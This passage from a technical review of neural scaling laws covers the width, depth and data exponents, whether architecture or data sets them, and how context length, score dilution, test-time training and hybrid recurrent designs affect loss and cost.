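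Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how much each layer changes a token's representation. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the representations of 99.6 percent of tokens changed by small, fairly even amounts across the middle layers. Deeper models made proportionally smaller changes per layer, and successive changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This looks more like repeated noisy estimates of the same correction than a sequence of increasingly abstract steps. Averaging the independent errors of ℓ layers divides the overall error by the square root of ℓ. Near its minimum, loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/ℓ.

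The team can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent. Layers may also form a few groups with distinct functions and average out errors only within each group.

### From three laws to one compute curve

Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12m² parameters, so a model of depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ. For a fixed N, the designer has to choose between width and depth. Widening a model by 1 percent costs twice as many parameters as deepening it by 1 percent, so at the best shape the width term is twice the depth term:

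c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, which gives m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore constant. If m and ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(-1/3).

For data, Liu and Gore assume that training uses each text once, with well-chosen settings, so that the number of tokens D grows in proportion to τ. The training term then falls as D^(-1/3). With both exponents in the Chinchilla law now equal to 1/3, the formula γ = αβ/(α+β) gives (1/9)/(2/3) = 1/6, so reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6). This exponent, 0.167, lies between the 0.155 of the original Chinchilla fit and the 0.178 of the later refit.

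Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute. A design with a 10 percent lower coefficient needs only (0.9)^6 = 0.53 times the compute for the same loss, at every scale. Liu and Gore conclude that the coefficients deserve most of the near-term research. Their example is Muon, a newer optimizer that appears to speed up training by a constant factor over the standard optimizer, Adam, with little change in the exponent.

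### The fits to real models

Liu and Gore tested the formula on eight Pythia models, on 245 results reconstructed from the Chinchilla experiments, and on 404 results from Farseer, a model family that another team trained to study scaling. In their main fits, they hold the exponents at the predicted values and adjust only the coefficients. They also report fits in which the exponents are free to vary.

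| Model family | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The agreement is good but not exact. Farseer's parameter exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. The stated errors are also too small because they omit the uncertainty from choosing which runs to include. The earlier depth study fitted a different selection of the same Chinchilla results and got a data exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.34. These differences have a modest effect on forecasts. Farseer's two exponents imply a compute exponent of 0.161, so halving the reducible loss would take about 73 times the compute, compared with 64 times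 if both exponents were 1/3.

The coefficients vary more between families. The best number of training tokens per parameter is about 21 for Farseer and 36 for Chinchilla. The best ratio of width to depth is about 64 for Chinchilla and 37 for Pythia, although this ratio hardly matters near the optimum. For Chinchilla, any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent.

Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification. They concede that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to settle the width and depth laws. The Farseer models can't be used to separate the two laws, because their width and depth always grow in proportion. The formula is meant only for large, well-trained models. Liu and Gore left the two smallest Pythia models out of the width and depth fits, along with the Chinchilla runs that had the least data and the Farseer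 runs with the highest loss. The LSTM's lower exponent therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, since every model in that comparison had fewer than 30 million parameters.

A larger weakness is that all three families are ordinary dense transformers. Their agreement suggests that the exponents stay similar when the dataset and training team change, but it can't show that they would with a different architecture.

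### Exponents from the structure of the data

The more established theory traces power laws to the data. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) assume that data have an intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent ways in which examples vary. A model learns from scattered examples and fills in the space between them. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples. If the model fills the gaps with straight-line approximations, its error shrinks as the square of that distance and its squared-error loss as the fourth power, so loss falls as D^(-4/d), where D is the number of examples. Halving the loss then takes 8 times the data when d = 12 (an exponent of 1/3) and 64 times when d = 24 (an exponent of 1/6).

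In a related account, a model's loss falls as a power law if the frequencies of skills or facts in its dataset also follow a power law, with a few common ones and many rare ones, and the model learns the common ones first.

The dimension formula fits artificial tasks well, but it fits standard image datasets less clearly. Bahri and colleagues found that switching datasets or adding noise to the images strongly changed the exponent, while merging the labels into broader categories didn't.

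On the simplest reading, architecture has no effect on the exponent here either, provided the model is flexible enough. The two theories disagree about whether better data could steepen the curve, as Bahri and colleagues' theory allows, or only lower it, as Liu and Gore's implies. In a more detailed version of their theory, Bahri and colleagues derive the exponent from a kernel, a function that describes which inputs a model treats as similar. The kernel depends on the model as well as the data, so two architectures could have different exponents on the same text.

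Both theories may hold, but at different stages of training. Liu and Gore cite a calculation, based on the statistics of language, that predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. That range matches early training, when a model's predictions are still fairly flat. Later the predictions sharpen, the softmax becomes the bottleneck, and the exponent rises to about 1/3.

### Power laws without power-law data

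Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether neural scaling laws require power laws in the data. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Nothing in these sequences follows a power law. Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still improved as a power law in both parameters and data, with exponents of about 1.03 and 0.75 respectively. Exponential curves fitted the results much worse.

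This supports Liu and Gore's claim that power laws can arise from learning itself. But it doesn't support a fixed exponent, because in a network of 1,000 points both exponents were about 0.67. Barkeshli and colleagues then tested text increasingly similar to real language. For artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, the parameter exponent was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for a two-layer one. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.46.

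Liu and Gore could reply that the simplest of these texts are too unpredictable for the softmax argument to apply. That wouldn't explain the results on real text, where two-layer transformers had a data exponent of about 0.51. But these models are very shallow and may be outside the range where the formula should hold.

The same experiments suggest that the exponent depends on the rules for setting initial weights and learning rates, which are part of neither the architecture nor the data. The parameter exponent on real text was about 0.35 with the standard rules and about 0.5 with a newer set designed to keep training stable as width grows. Barkeshli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

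They also question the additive formula that Liu and Gore share with the Chinchilla law. When they fitted a separate data curve to each Chinchilla model size, most exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6, and the error was about one-sixth as large. A fit with many more free constants is bound to be closer, but using one data exponent for all model sizes may still hide real variation.

### Architectures that do change the exponent

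The clearest counterexample to the claim that architecture can't change scaling exponents comes from chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. This task has an exact symmetry, because rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. Using the same 34 million molecules, they compared a network without this symmetry built in to three that build it in, in increasingly elaborate ways.

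| Network | How it represents geometry | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order geometric features | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Data alone can't explain these differences, because every network saw the same data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry during training, by giving it five rotated copies of each molecule and penalizing its errors on them. Its compute exponent stayed at about 0.14, and training with the extra copies took six times as much compute.

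The experiments were limited to models that fit on a single GPU. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh took eSEN's training settings from earlier work but tuned the other networks themselves. They also assumed a loss floor of zero, although separate fits supported that. An earlier study of a different geometric task found that the unconstrained design had the higher parameter exponent.

The force-field results don't directly contradict Liu and Gore, because the softmax argument doesn't apply to networks that output energies and forces instead of probabilities over a vocabulary. Language also has no known symmetry as exact as rotation. The closest parallel may be its nested structure of words, phrases and sentences. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a review and theory of such comparisons, describes experiments on artificial languages with this kind of hierarchy. Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring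 symbols in a fixed pattern, scaled faster than transformers on these languages because their structure matched the rules that generated the text.

In other controlled studies, slopes also change with the design. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, trained recurrent networks to predict Wikipedia text character by character. Adding units helped much more when the number of connections per unit grew in proportion. Giving each unit more memory helped less when the units combined their inputs in a simpler way. These networks are small, and the slopes are for total error, with no floor subtracted. In image classification, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the larger model had a higher data exponent in each of three architectural families. Their language models, all of one design, had exponents close to 1/3, slightly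 lower for the larger ones.

Wang, however, cites work on machine translation in which data exponents stayed stable under several changes, and a study of optimizers in which fixing the exponents made forecasts more stable. Strong exceptions to stable exponents come mostly from tasks with a known structure that could be built into the architecture. For ordinary text, no one has identified a comparable structure that transformers fail to use.

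### Leaving the shared class

Liu and Gore expect mixture of experts and looped transformers to change only the coefficients, as long as the three mechanisms still operate. Measurements on mixtures cast some doubt on this prediction. A developer who adds experts as the budget grows could keep lowering the coefficient, which would look like a steeper slope. But Tian's team found that the advantage of mixtures grew even when the share of active experts stayed fixed. Wang also cites a looped mixture-of-experts model with a steeper compute curve, though it differed from its baseline in several other ways.

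The theory allows for architectures that break one of the mechanisms, and depth is the best-understood case. Suppose the ideal processing of a token is a smooth, continuous change, and each of the ℓ layers carries out one short step of it. Each step then has an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, the total error is proportional to ℓ^(-3/2), and the loss, which is proportional to the square of the total error, falls as ℓ^(-3).

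Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues produced this behaviour by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128 layers. When the 128-layer network applied the same transformation at every layer, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at the end. It rose further when layers imitated a more accurate method of numerical integration. When the target's layers were unrelated to one another, the exponent stayed near 1. It also stayed near 1 for smooth targets with sharply peaked outputs, because training was still incomplete. The higher exponents may therefore not carry over to language, whose outputs are peaked and whose ideal processing may not be smooth.

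The gain would also be smaller than the increase in the depth exponent from 1 to 3 suggests. With a depth term of ℓ^(-3), the best width grows as the cube of depth, and the loss from limited size falls as N^(-3/7). Combined with the unchanged data term, this raises the compute exponent from 1/6 to 3/16, so halving the reducible loss would take 40 times the compute instead of 64. If the new design and a current one performed equally at some reference budget, the new one would match the current design's loss at a thousand times that budget with 2.2 times less compute, and at a million times with 4.6 times less. Even with no depth error, the reducible loss would fall only as C^(-1/5), because the width and training terms would remain.

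To improve on the 1/3 law for training time, Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest optimizers that outperform plain gradient descent, or a model that narrows down groups of tokens in stages instead of choosing from the whole vocabulary at once. The second idea would avoid very peaked outputs, but the softmaxes inside attention might still produce the 1/3 law. For width, storing features without overlap would improve on the 1/m law only if feature frequencies fell faster than the inverse square of their rank.

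Even if the exponents are fixed, the loss floor L₀ could still change, so a longer context or a searchable memory could bring a growing gain by lowering it.

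## Does a longer context keep improving predictions?

The simplest way to lower the loss floor is to let a model read more text before each prediction. More text can't hurt an ideal predictor, which could ignore anything that didn't help. But real models need more memory and arithmetic for every token they read, and they use distant text much less reliably than nearby text.

### What length costs

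Each attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer scores each earlier token by multiplying the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so a model stores them instead of recomputing them. In a model with a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, each token adds 2 × 8,192 numbers per layer, or about 1.3 million across all layers. At two bytes per number, that is 2.6 megabytes per token and 2.6 terabytes for a million tokens. Many models reduce this several-fold by letting groups of queries share keys and values, but the memory required still grows in proportion to context length.

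The arithmetic per token also grows with context length. If m is the model's width, scoring n earlier tokens takes about 2nm FLOPs per layer, and averaging their values takes another 2nm. The rest of the layer has about 12m² parameters, so it takes about 24m² FLOPs. The two amounts are equal when 4nm = 24m², or n = 6m. At a width of 8,192, attention takes more arithmetic than the rest of the layer after about 49,000 tokens, and about 20 times as much at a million tokens. Averaged over a whole document, the ratio is half as large as at the end, because earlier tokens have less text before them.

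Measured training times roughly match this count. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained a 750-million-parameter model with different context windows, using the same number of tokens each time. Training took 36 GPU-hours with a window of 512 tokens and 118 with a window of 32,768, a 3.3-fold increase, compared with the 2.7-fold increase that the count predicts.

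The formula C = 6ND omits this computation, so comparisons that rely on it treat longer context as needing no extra compute. Developers usually limit the extra compute by training on short sequences and adding a brief final stage on long ones. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that extending the context of Meta's Llama-2-7B from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 took 3.4 billion training tokens on top of the original 2 trillion.

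### How loss falls with length

One way to measure the value of context is to take a trained model, hide all but the last l tokens of a text, and record its loss on the next token. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, did this with Llama 3.1 models on web text and found that a simple curve fits the results well:

L = C₀ + C₁ l^(-δ)

Here C₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited context, and δ sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as context grows. The curve has the same form as a scaling law, with context length in place of compute. Earlier, *LongNet* (2023) reported lower test loss with longer windows, and in 2024 Google published similar power-law curves for Gemini 1.5 that extended to about a million tokens of text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats the power law as a hypothesis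 about language itself and derives scaling laws for training from it.

Distant text could keep improving predictions because the parts of a long passage share a lot of information. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) split passages from old books and Wikipedia into equal halves and used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much the first half reveals about the second. This shared information grew as l^p, where l is the passage's length and p is between 0 and 1, across thousands of tokens.

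The benefit per token still shrinks with length, as l^(p-1), because the longer second half also has more tokens to predict. This matches Shi's curve if δ = 1 − p. With p = 0.5, an early estimate from very short texts, doubling the context would remove 29 percent of the loss above C₀. With p = 0.95, a later estimate that is probably too high, it would remove only about 3 percent.

The total gain is limited because nearby words are enough for most predictions. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) found that the last 32 to 96 tokens were enough for a confident prediction in roughly 80 to 90 percent of cases. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) looked for tokens that depend on distant text in government reports of about 32,000 tokens. A token qualified if a reference model predicted it fairly well with the full context, but its probability fell more than sevenfold (a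 loss of more than 2 nats) when the model was given only the last 4,096 tokens. Only 1.42 percent of tokens qualified.

Gains on so few tokens can still matter. A gain of 2 nats on 1.42 percent of tokens lowers the average loss by about 0.03 nats. In the earlier worked example, lowering the floor by that much would have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 1.7 at x = 1,000 and by nearly 4 at x = 1,000,000. This estimate is rough because it leaves out tokens that gained less or that the longer context made harder to predict, and it ignores the compute needed to process the extra context. Government reports also aren't typical text.

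Average loss is also a poor guide to whether a model can find things in a long text. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) compared a transformer with an alternative design after extra training at 32,000 tokens, with one run of each. On old books, the alternative's loss was consistently about 0.044 nats lower at every range of positions beyond 4,096 tokens. But it was worse than the transformer at finding a passkey, a short code hidden in the text, at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

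One remedy is to measure loss only on the tokens that need distant text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits scaling laws to both this measure, called LongPPL, and ordinary loss on short texts. LongPPL can be unstable for documents with fewer than 10 such tokens.

Training on long texts also improves predictions, with diminishing returns. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tested Hunyuan-A13B on texts of 64,000 tokens at successive points in its long-context training. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell by about the same amount each time the number of long-context training tokens grew tenfold.

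### Does length change the slope?

These curves don't show whether a longer context makes extra training compute more valuable. Testing this directly would require training models at several context lengths, each over a wide range of compute budgets, and fitting a separate exponent for each length. No one appears to have published such an experiment. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper that surveys the field, concludes that the closest counterparts to a Chinchilla law for context are curves for particular mechanisms.

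Montgomery and colleagues model a system's score on a task as one term that rises with training compute multiplied by another that rises with prompt length. Both terms level off, and the score drops sharply once the prompt exceeds the model's window. Because the terms multiply, extra compute adds more points when the prompt is long. But they use the same exponent for compute at every prompt length, so their formula can't show whether the slope changes with length.

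The data are also narrow. The team fitted the formula to 12 versions of two Llama-2 models whose training compute differed by a factor of two, and lengthened the prompts mainly by adding worked examples. When they applied the formula to five other models, spanning an 80-fold range of compute, 13 of the 15 predictions were within 7 points of the real score, and the worst was off by 26 points.

Shi and colleagues predict that the exponent for data, which sets the slope, falls as the context grows. They split loss into the part an ideal model would still have with l tokens of context and the part a real model adds by learning imperfectly. Longer context reduces the first part. But longer contexts also vary in more independent ways, so by the dimension argument of Bahri and colleagues, a model needs more examples to cover them.

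To test this, the team trained a small GPT-2-style model on 200 million to 750 million tokens with various context lengths. Each amount of data had a best context length, beyond which even relevant context raised the loss. This best length increased with the amount of data.

If this pattern holds, the gain from longer context grows with scale, even though longer context lowers the exponent. With little data, the long-context model is worse because it hasn't learned to use the extra text. With more data, it overtakes the short-context model and its loss approaches a lower floor. But the experiment covers only one model size and less than a fourfold range of data, and Shi and colleagues did not fit a separate exponent for each context length.

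### When the training window is too long

Uzunoglu and colleagues varied model size instead of data, training models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. They used only books of at least 65,536 tokens so that long windows would contain mostly continuous text. Within each model size, the runs differed only in window length, which increased by doubling from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

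They then tested the models on short texts, with no context beyond the test item. At all four model sizes, performance improved as the context window grew to an intermediate length, then declined. The best window was longer for tests with longer texts.

| Test | Mean length (tokens) | Best training window | Window ÷ mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, next-token prediction | 28 | 512 | 18 |
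| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 | 32 |
| LAMBADA, word prediction | 88 | 2,048 | 23 |
| SuperGLUE, language understanding | 135 | 2,048 | 15 |
| WikiSPAN, next-token prediction | 504 | 8,192 | 16 |

On these tests, performance levelled off or worsened once the window reached roughly 15 to 32 times the mean length of the test text. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the relationship approximate. Each window they tested was twice as long as the one before, which alone could produce most of the spread in the ratios. The best window for Penn Treebank was the shortest one they tried, so the true optimum may be even shorter. None of the tests used long documents, so the results don't show that long windows are bad for reading them.

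In a control experiment, the team filled long windows with unrelated 512-token chunks from different books. The loss was almost the same at every window length, which suggests that both the initial improvement and the later decline depend on relevant distant text rather than on window length itself.

Their explanation is that training does less to store a fact in a model's parameters if the model can find that fact earlier in the window, so the model does worse when it has to answer without that context. To test this more directly, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each accompanied by eight documents. Some models received documents from the question's own field, others from unrelated fields. The models trained with relevant documents did better when the test included helpful documents, but scored 3.7 to 7.5 points lower than the other models when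 the test documents were irrelevant.

This explanation is compatible with Shi's, in which long context is harder to learn from, but the two have different implications for larger training runs. If the difficulty of learning is the main cause, the best window should grow with the amount of data, and frontier models train on thousands of times as many tokens as these models did. If the cause is that models store less in their parameters, more data may not remove the problem. The decline also occurred in larger models in these experiments, but all of them trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

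Released models show a similar pattern. Long-context versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 score lower on standard benchmarks than their short-context versions, but they also went through further training, which could have affected the scores.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained on the same number of tokens at every window length, so the runs with the longest windows used far more compute. Matching the runs on compute would make long windows look worse, because a model with a short window could then train on more text or have more parameters.

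### Why models use less than they can read

A model's advertised context window is the amount of text it can accept, which may be much more than it can use well. Montgomery and colleagues used RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, to test a version of Llama-2-13B with its window extended to 128,000 tokens. It scored 82 percent on texts of 4,000 tokens and 16 percent on texts of 128,000.

Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They hid the answer to a question at a random point in about 16,000 tokens of text and gave the model only the last part, varying its length. Accuracy rose until that part reached about 6,000 tokens and then fell, although a longer part was more likely to contain the answer. In a related test on Qwen3 models, larger models could use more text before their accuracy fell.

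Part of the problem comes from the softmax in attention. Suppose that one earlier token holds the needed information and has a score of s, while n other tokens, the distractors, each have a score of s − g. The softmax then gives the target a weight of

e^s / (e^s + n e^(s-g)) = 1 / (1 + n e^(-g))

With a gap of g = 10, the target gets about 96 percent of the weight among a thousand distractors but only 2 percent among a million. Restoring it to 96 percent would take a gap of 16.9, because offsetting a thousandfold increase in distractors means adding ln(1,000), or 6.9, to the gap. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues call this effect score dilution in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) and prove that, in the worst case, the necessary gap grows with the logarithm of the context length.

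The required gap grows only logarithmically, so dilution isn't an absolute limit. Training can widen the gap, and a model can use its many layers and attention heads to narrow the search. But wide gaps may take a long time to learn. If attention scores grow with the cube root of training time, as in the softmax argument for the one-third law, raising the gap from 10 to 16.9 would take nearly five times as much training.

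The formula also simplifies real text, in which most tokens are probably easy to distinguish from the target but a few closely resemble it. Just ten of these close distractors, each with a gap of 2, leave the target with 42 percent of the weight. This may be why a long computer program with many similar functions is harder to search than unrelated text of the same length.

### Thinking longer or training briefly

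A longer chain of thought can help overcome dilution only if some intermediate token attends strongly to the target, because each token the model writes draws on the context through the same attention weights. If a thinking token puts 2 percent of its attention on the target, the target supplies only 2 percent of the average that the attention step passes on.

Bansal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to find a single-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, or one faulty entry in a log of up to 500 bank transactions. The error stayed the same while the surrounding material grew. Accuracy fell sharply with length. Thinking tokens improved accuracy on short inputs but helped little on the longest ones.

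The proposed alternative is a form of test-time training, which updates some of a model's weights on the text it is reading. Updating all the weights would be impractical because every update would change the stored keys and values, and the model would have to process the whole context again. One full update takes about as much compute as generating 1.2 tokens for every token in the context.

Their method, query-only test-time training (qTTT), avoids this by changing only the weights that produce queries. The model reads the full context once and stores its keys and values. It then repeatedly picks a short span at random, predicts each token in it, and adjusts the query weights to reduce the loss. Finally, it answers the question with the adjusted weights. The main experiments used 32 updates on spans of 128 tokens, which take about as much compute as generating 8,192 thinking tokens.

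With compute matched this way, qTTT had the best average scores on two collections of long-context tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average scores rose by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about documents, conversations and code, and by 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, which includes question answering and summarization. On questions about long conversations, accuracy rose from 30.8 to 43.6 percent. Using thinking tokens sometimes gave worse results than answering directly. On summarization, where finding a particular passage matters less, qTTT did only about as well as thinking tokens.

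The reason for the improvement is only partly clear. Bansal and colleagues prove that an update widens the gap between target and distractors if the training loss directly rewards attention to the target. But the method trains on random spans, before the relevant passage has been identified. In measurements on the bug and transaction tasks, it does keep more attention on the target as the context grows, so the updates seem to have the intended effect at least on those tasks.

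These results concern the return on inference compute, so they don't show that long context steepens the training curve. They also come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may have less dilution to correct. qTTT also doesn't reduce the memory or compute needed to hold a long context, since the model still has to store every key and value and attend to all of them for each new token. Avoiding this requires a model that compresses what it reads into a fixed-size state or into its weights.

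## Can a model learn from an ever-longer context at a fixed cost per token?

With full attention, each new token takes more memory and arithmetic than the last. A fixed-size state, like the LSTM's, takes the same amount of both to update however long the text becomes. It can't hold everything, so how well it works depends heavily on the rule for what to discard.

### The limit on a fixed state

A state of S bits can take at most 2^S values. If there are more than 2^S possible texts, at least two must leave the model in the same state. The model then gives the same output for both, so it can't reproduce both correctly. *Repeat After Me* (2024) applies this argument to copying and concludes that the state has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. Adding parameters or using a more complex update rule doesn't help, because the proof allows any number of parameters and any update rule.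 *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) extends the bound to newer designs, including some whose state is itself a small neural network.

The bound applies to arbitrary text, and ordinary text is far more compressible. At the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits, a million tokens contain roughly 2.4 million bits. One recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a state of about 550,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each. In principle, a perfect compressor could fit a million tokens of ordinary text into that one layer.

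Real update rules fall far short of this. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured how many pairs of tokens a model could learn to store and
 recall, retrieving the second token of each pair from the first. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a state of n numbers held about n/36 pairs, and this capacity depended much less on the model's parameter count than on n. At 16 bits per number, each pair takes up about 576 bits of state, although specifying one token out of 32,768 takes only 15 bits.

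### Rules for updating the state

Linear attention is the simplest of these designs. It drops the softmax and keeps one matrix M in place of the stored keys and values. For each token, it adds the matrix v kᵀ to M, where k is the token's key and v is its value. Multiplying M by a query q then returns the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches q. Retrieval is exact if the keys are perpendicular to one another, but at most d keys can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so after d tokens the stored values must start to interfere.

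Later designs clear space before they write. Mamba 2 shrinks the whole matrix slightly at each token, so that old entries fade. DeltaNet removes whatever M already holds under the new key. Gated DeltaNet combines the two:

M_t = α_t M_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, the key k_t has length 1, and the model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. A low α weakens every stored entry, while a β near 1 erases only the old entry under k_t, so a later query equal to k_t returns almost exactly v_t.

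In practice, models that use these states fall behind full attention on long texts. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, tested 3-billion-parameter models that combined Mamba 2 or Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent 8,000 tokens. For both, the gap with full attention widened as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, and their loss rose once the context passed 32,000 tokens. Part of that rise comes from the training recipe, in which batches of fewer, longer texts give noisier updates.

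### Keeping some attention

A hybrid model uses recurrent layers for most of its depth and full attention in the rest. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a hybrid with a transformer and a purely recurrent model, Gated DeltaNet, on short artificial programs. The transformer could look up one entry in a long list but failed to track a variable through many changes, while Gated DeltaNet could track the variable but failed at the lookup. The hybrid did both. It also solved tasks that required tracking a variable and then using it for a lookup, on which the other two models got worse as the tasks became harder.

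Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It is otherwise close to Olmo 3, which used sliding-window attention in place of the DeltaNet layers. With the same context-extension method, the hybrid scored 76.9 percent on the RULER retrieval tasks at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. A different extension method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored about three points higher than the hybrid.

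Hybrids have since reached frontier scale. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, accepts about a million tokens. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 69 layers with a variant of Gated DeltaNet and 24 with full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the median share of full-attention layers across seven hybrids from 2026 is one in four.

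The full-attention layers still store every token, so a hybrid's memory grows with length, at roughly a quarter of the usual rate. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test at a million tokens in which the hybrid Kimi Linear, a smaller predecessor of K3, took 1.84 milliseconds per output token, compared with 11.48 for a design with full attention in every layer.

Sparse attention keeps attention in every layer but limits what each query reads. In DeepSeek's V4 models, some layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, then select a small number of those entries for each query. Other layers compress much more strongly and attend to all the compressed entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token and 10 percent of the stored keys and values that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a hierarchical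 version of the selection step. Sparse attention therefore reduces the resources needed per token, as hybrids do, but doesn't keep them constant, because the store of compressed entries still grows with the text.

### Training on the text while reading it

Tandon and colleagues keep the cost per token fixed with a method called end-to-end test-time training (TTT-E2E). Their model is a transformer with sliding-window attention over 8,000 tokens. The model updates its weights as it reads, and anything older than the window can be retained only in those weights.

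The model takes in the text in batches of 1,000 tokens. It predicts each token from the ones before it, averages the loss over the batch, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have lowered that loss:

W_i = W_(i-1) − η ∇ℓ_i(W_(i-1))

Here W_i is the set of adjustable weights after batch i, ℓ_i is the average loss on that batch, and η is the step size. The model then reads the next batch with the new weights. The attention window must be at least as long as a batch, because otherwise the model would have no access to the start of the batch until the update.

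Only the feed-forward weights in the last quarter of the layers change. Updating the attention weights made training unstable. The number of updated layers sets the size of the memory. A 24-layer model fell behind full attention as the text grew when it updated only one or three layers, but kept pace with six and did about as well with twelve. Each updated layer also has a second feed-forward step that never changes, which protects what the model learned in training. To keep the total number of parameters equal, the team made all the feed-forward steps narrower.

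An ordinary model isn't trained for such updates, so TTT-E2E also changes the original training. The model reads each training text as it would in use, batch by batch, updating its weights after each batch (the inner loop). The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights, W_0, to lower the average loss across batches, with each batch's loss measured before the model trains on it. This requires differentiating through the inner updates, which are themselves computed from gradients.

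A small experiment shows how much this preparation matters. The team removed attention from a two-layer model, so its predictions could depend only on the current token and the updated weights. Test-time updates helped only slightly after ordinary training, but with the outer loop the model did almost as well as one with full attention, although the texts were only 128 tokens long.

### Loss, speed and recall

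For the main test, Tandon and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 164 billion tokens. They trained first on web text in 8,000-token stretches, then fine-tuned separate copies on books at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length, by about the same margin, while the other designs with a bounded window or state did worse relative to full attention as length increased. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed input 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

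TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention is mostly on early tokens, so it doesn't come from better use of distant text. It already exists in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when both models carry out the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention needs weights that suit every position, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the next batch. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, reexamined the published curves and found that the gap stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens, where both models can still attend to everything. So the updates make up for the attention that the sliding window removes, but they don't make loss fall faster with context length than it does under full attention.

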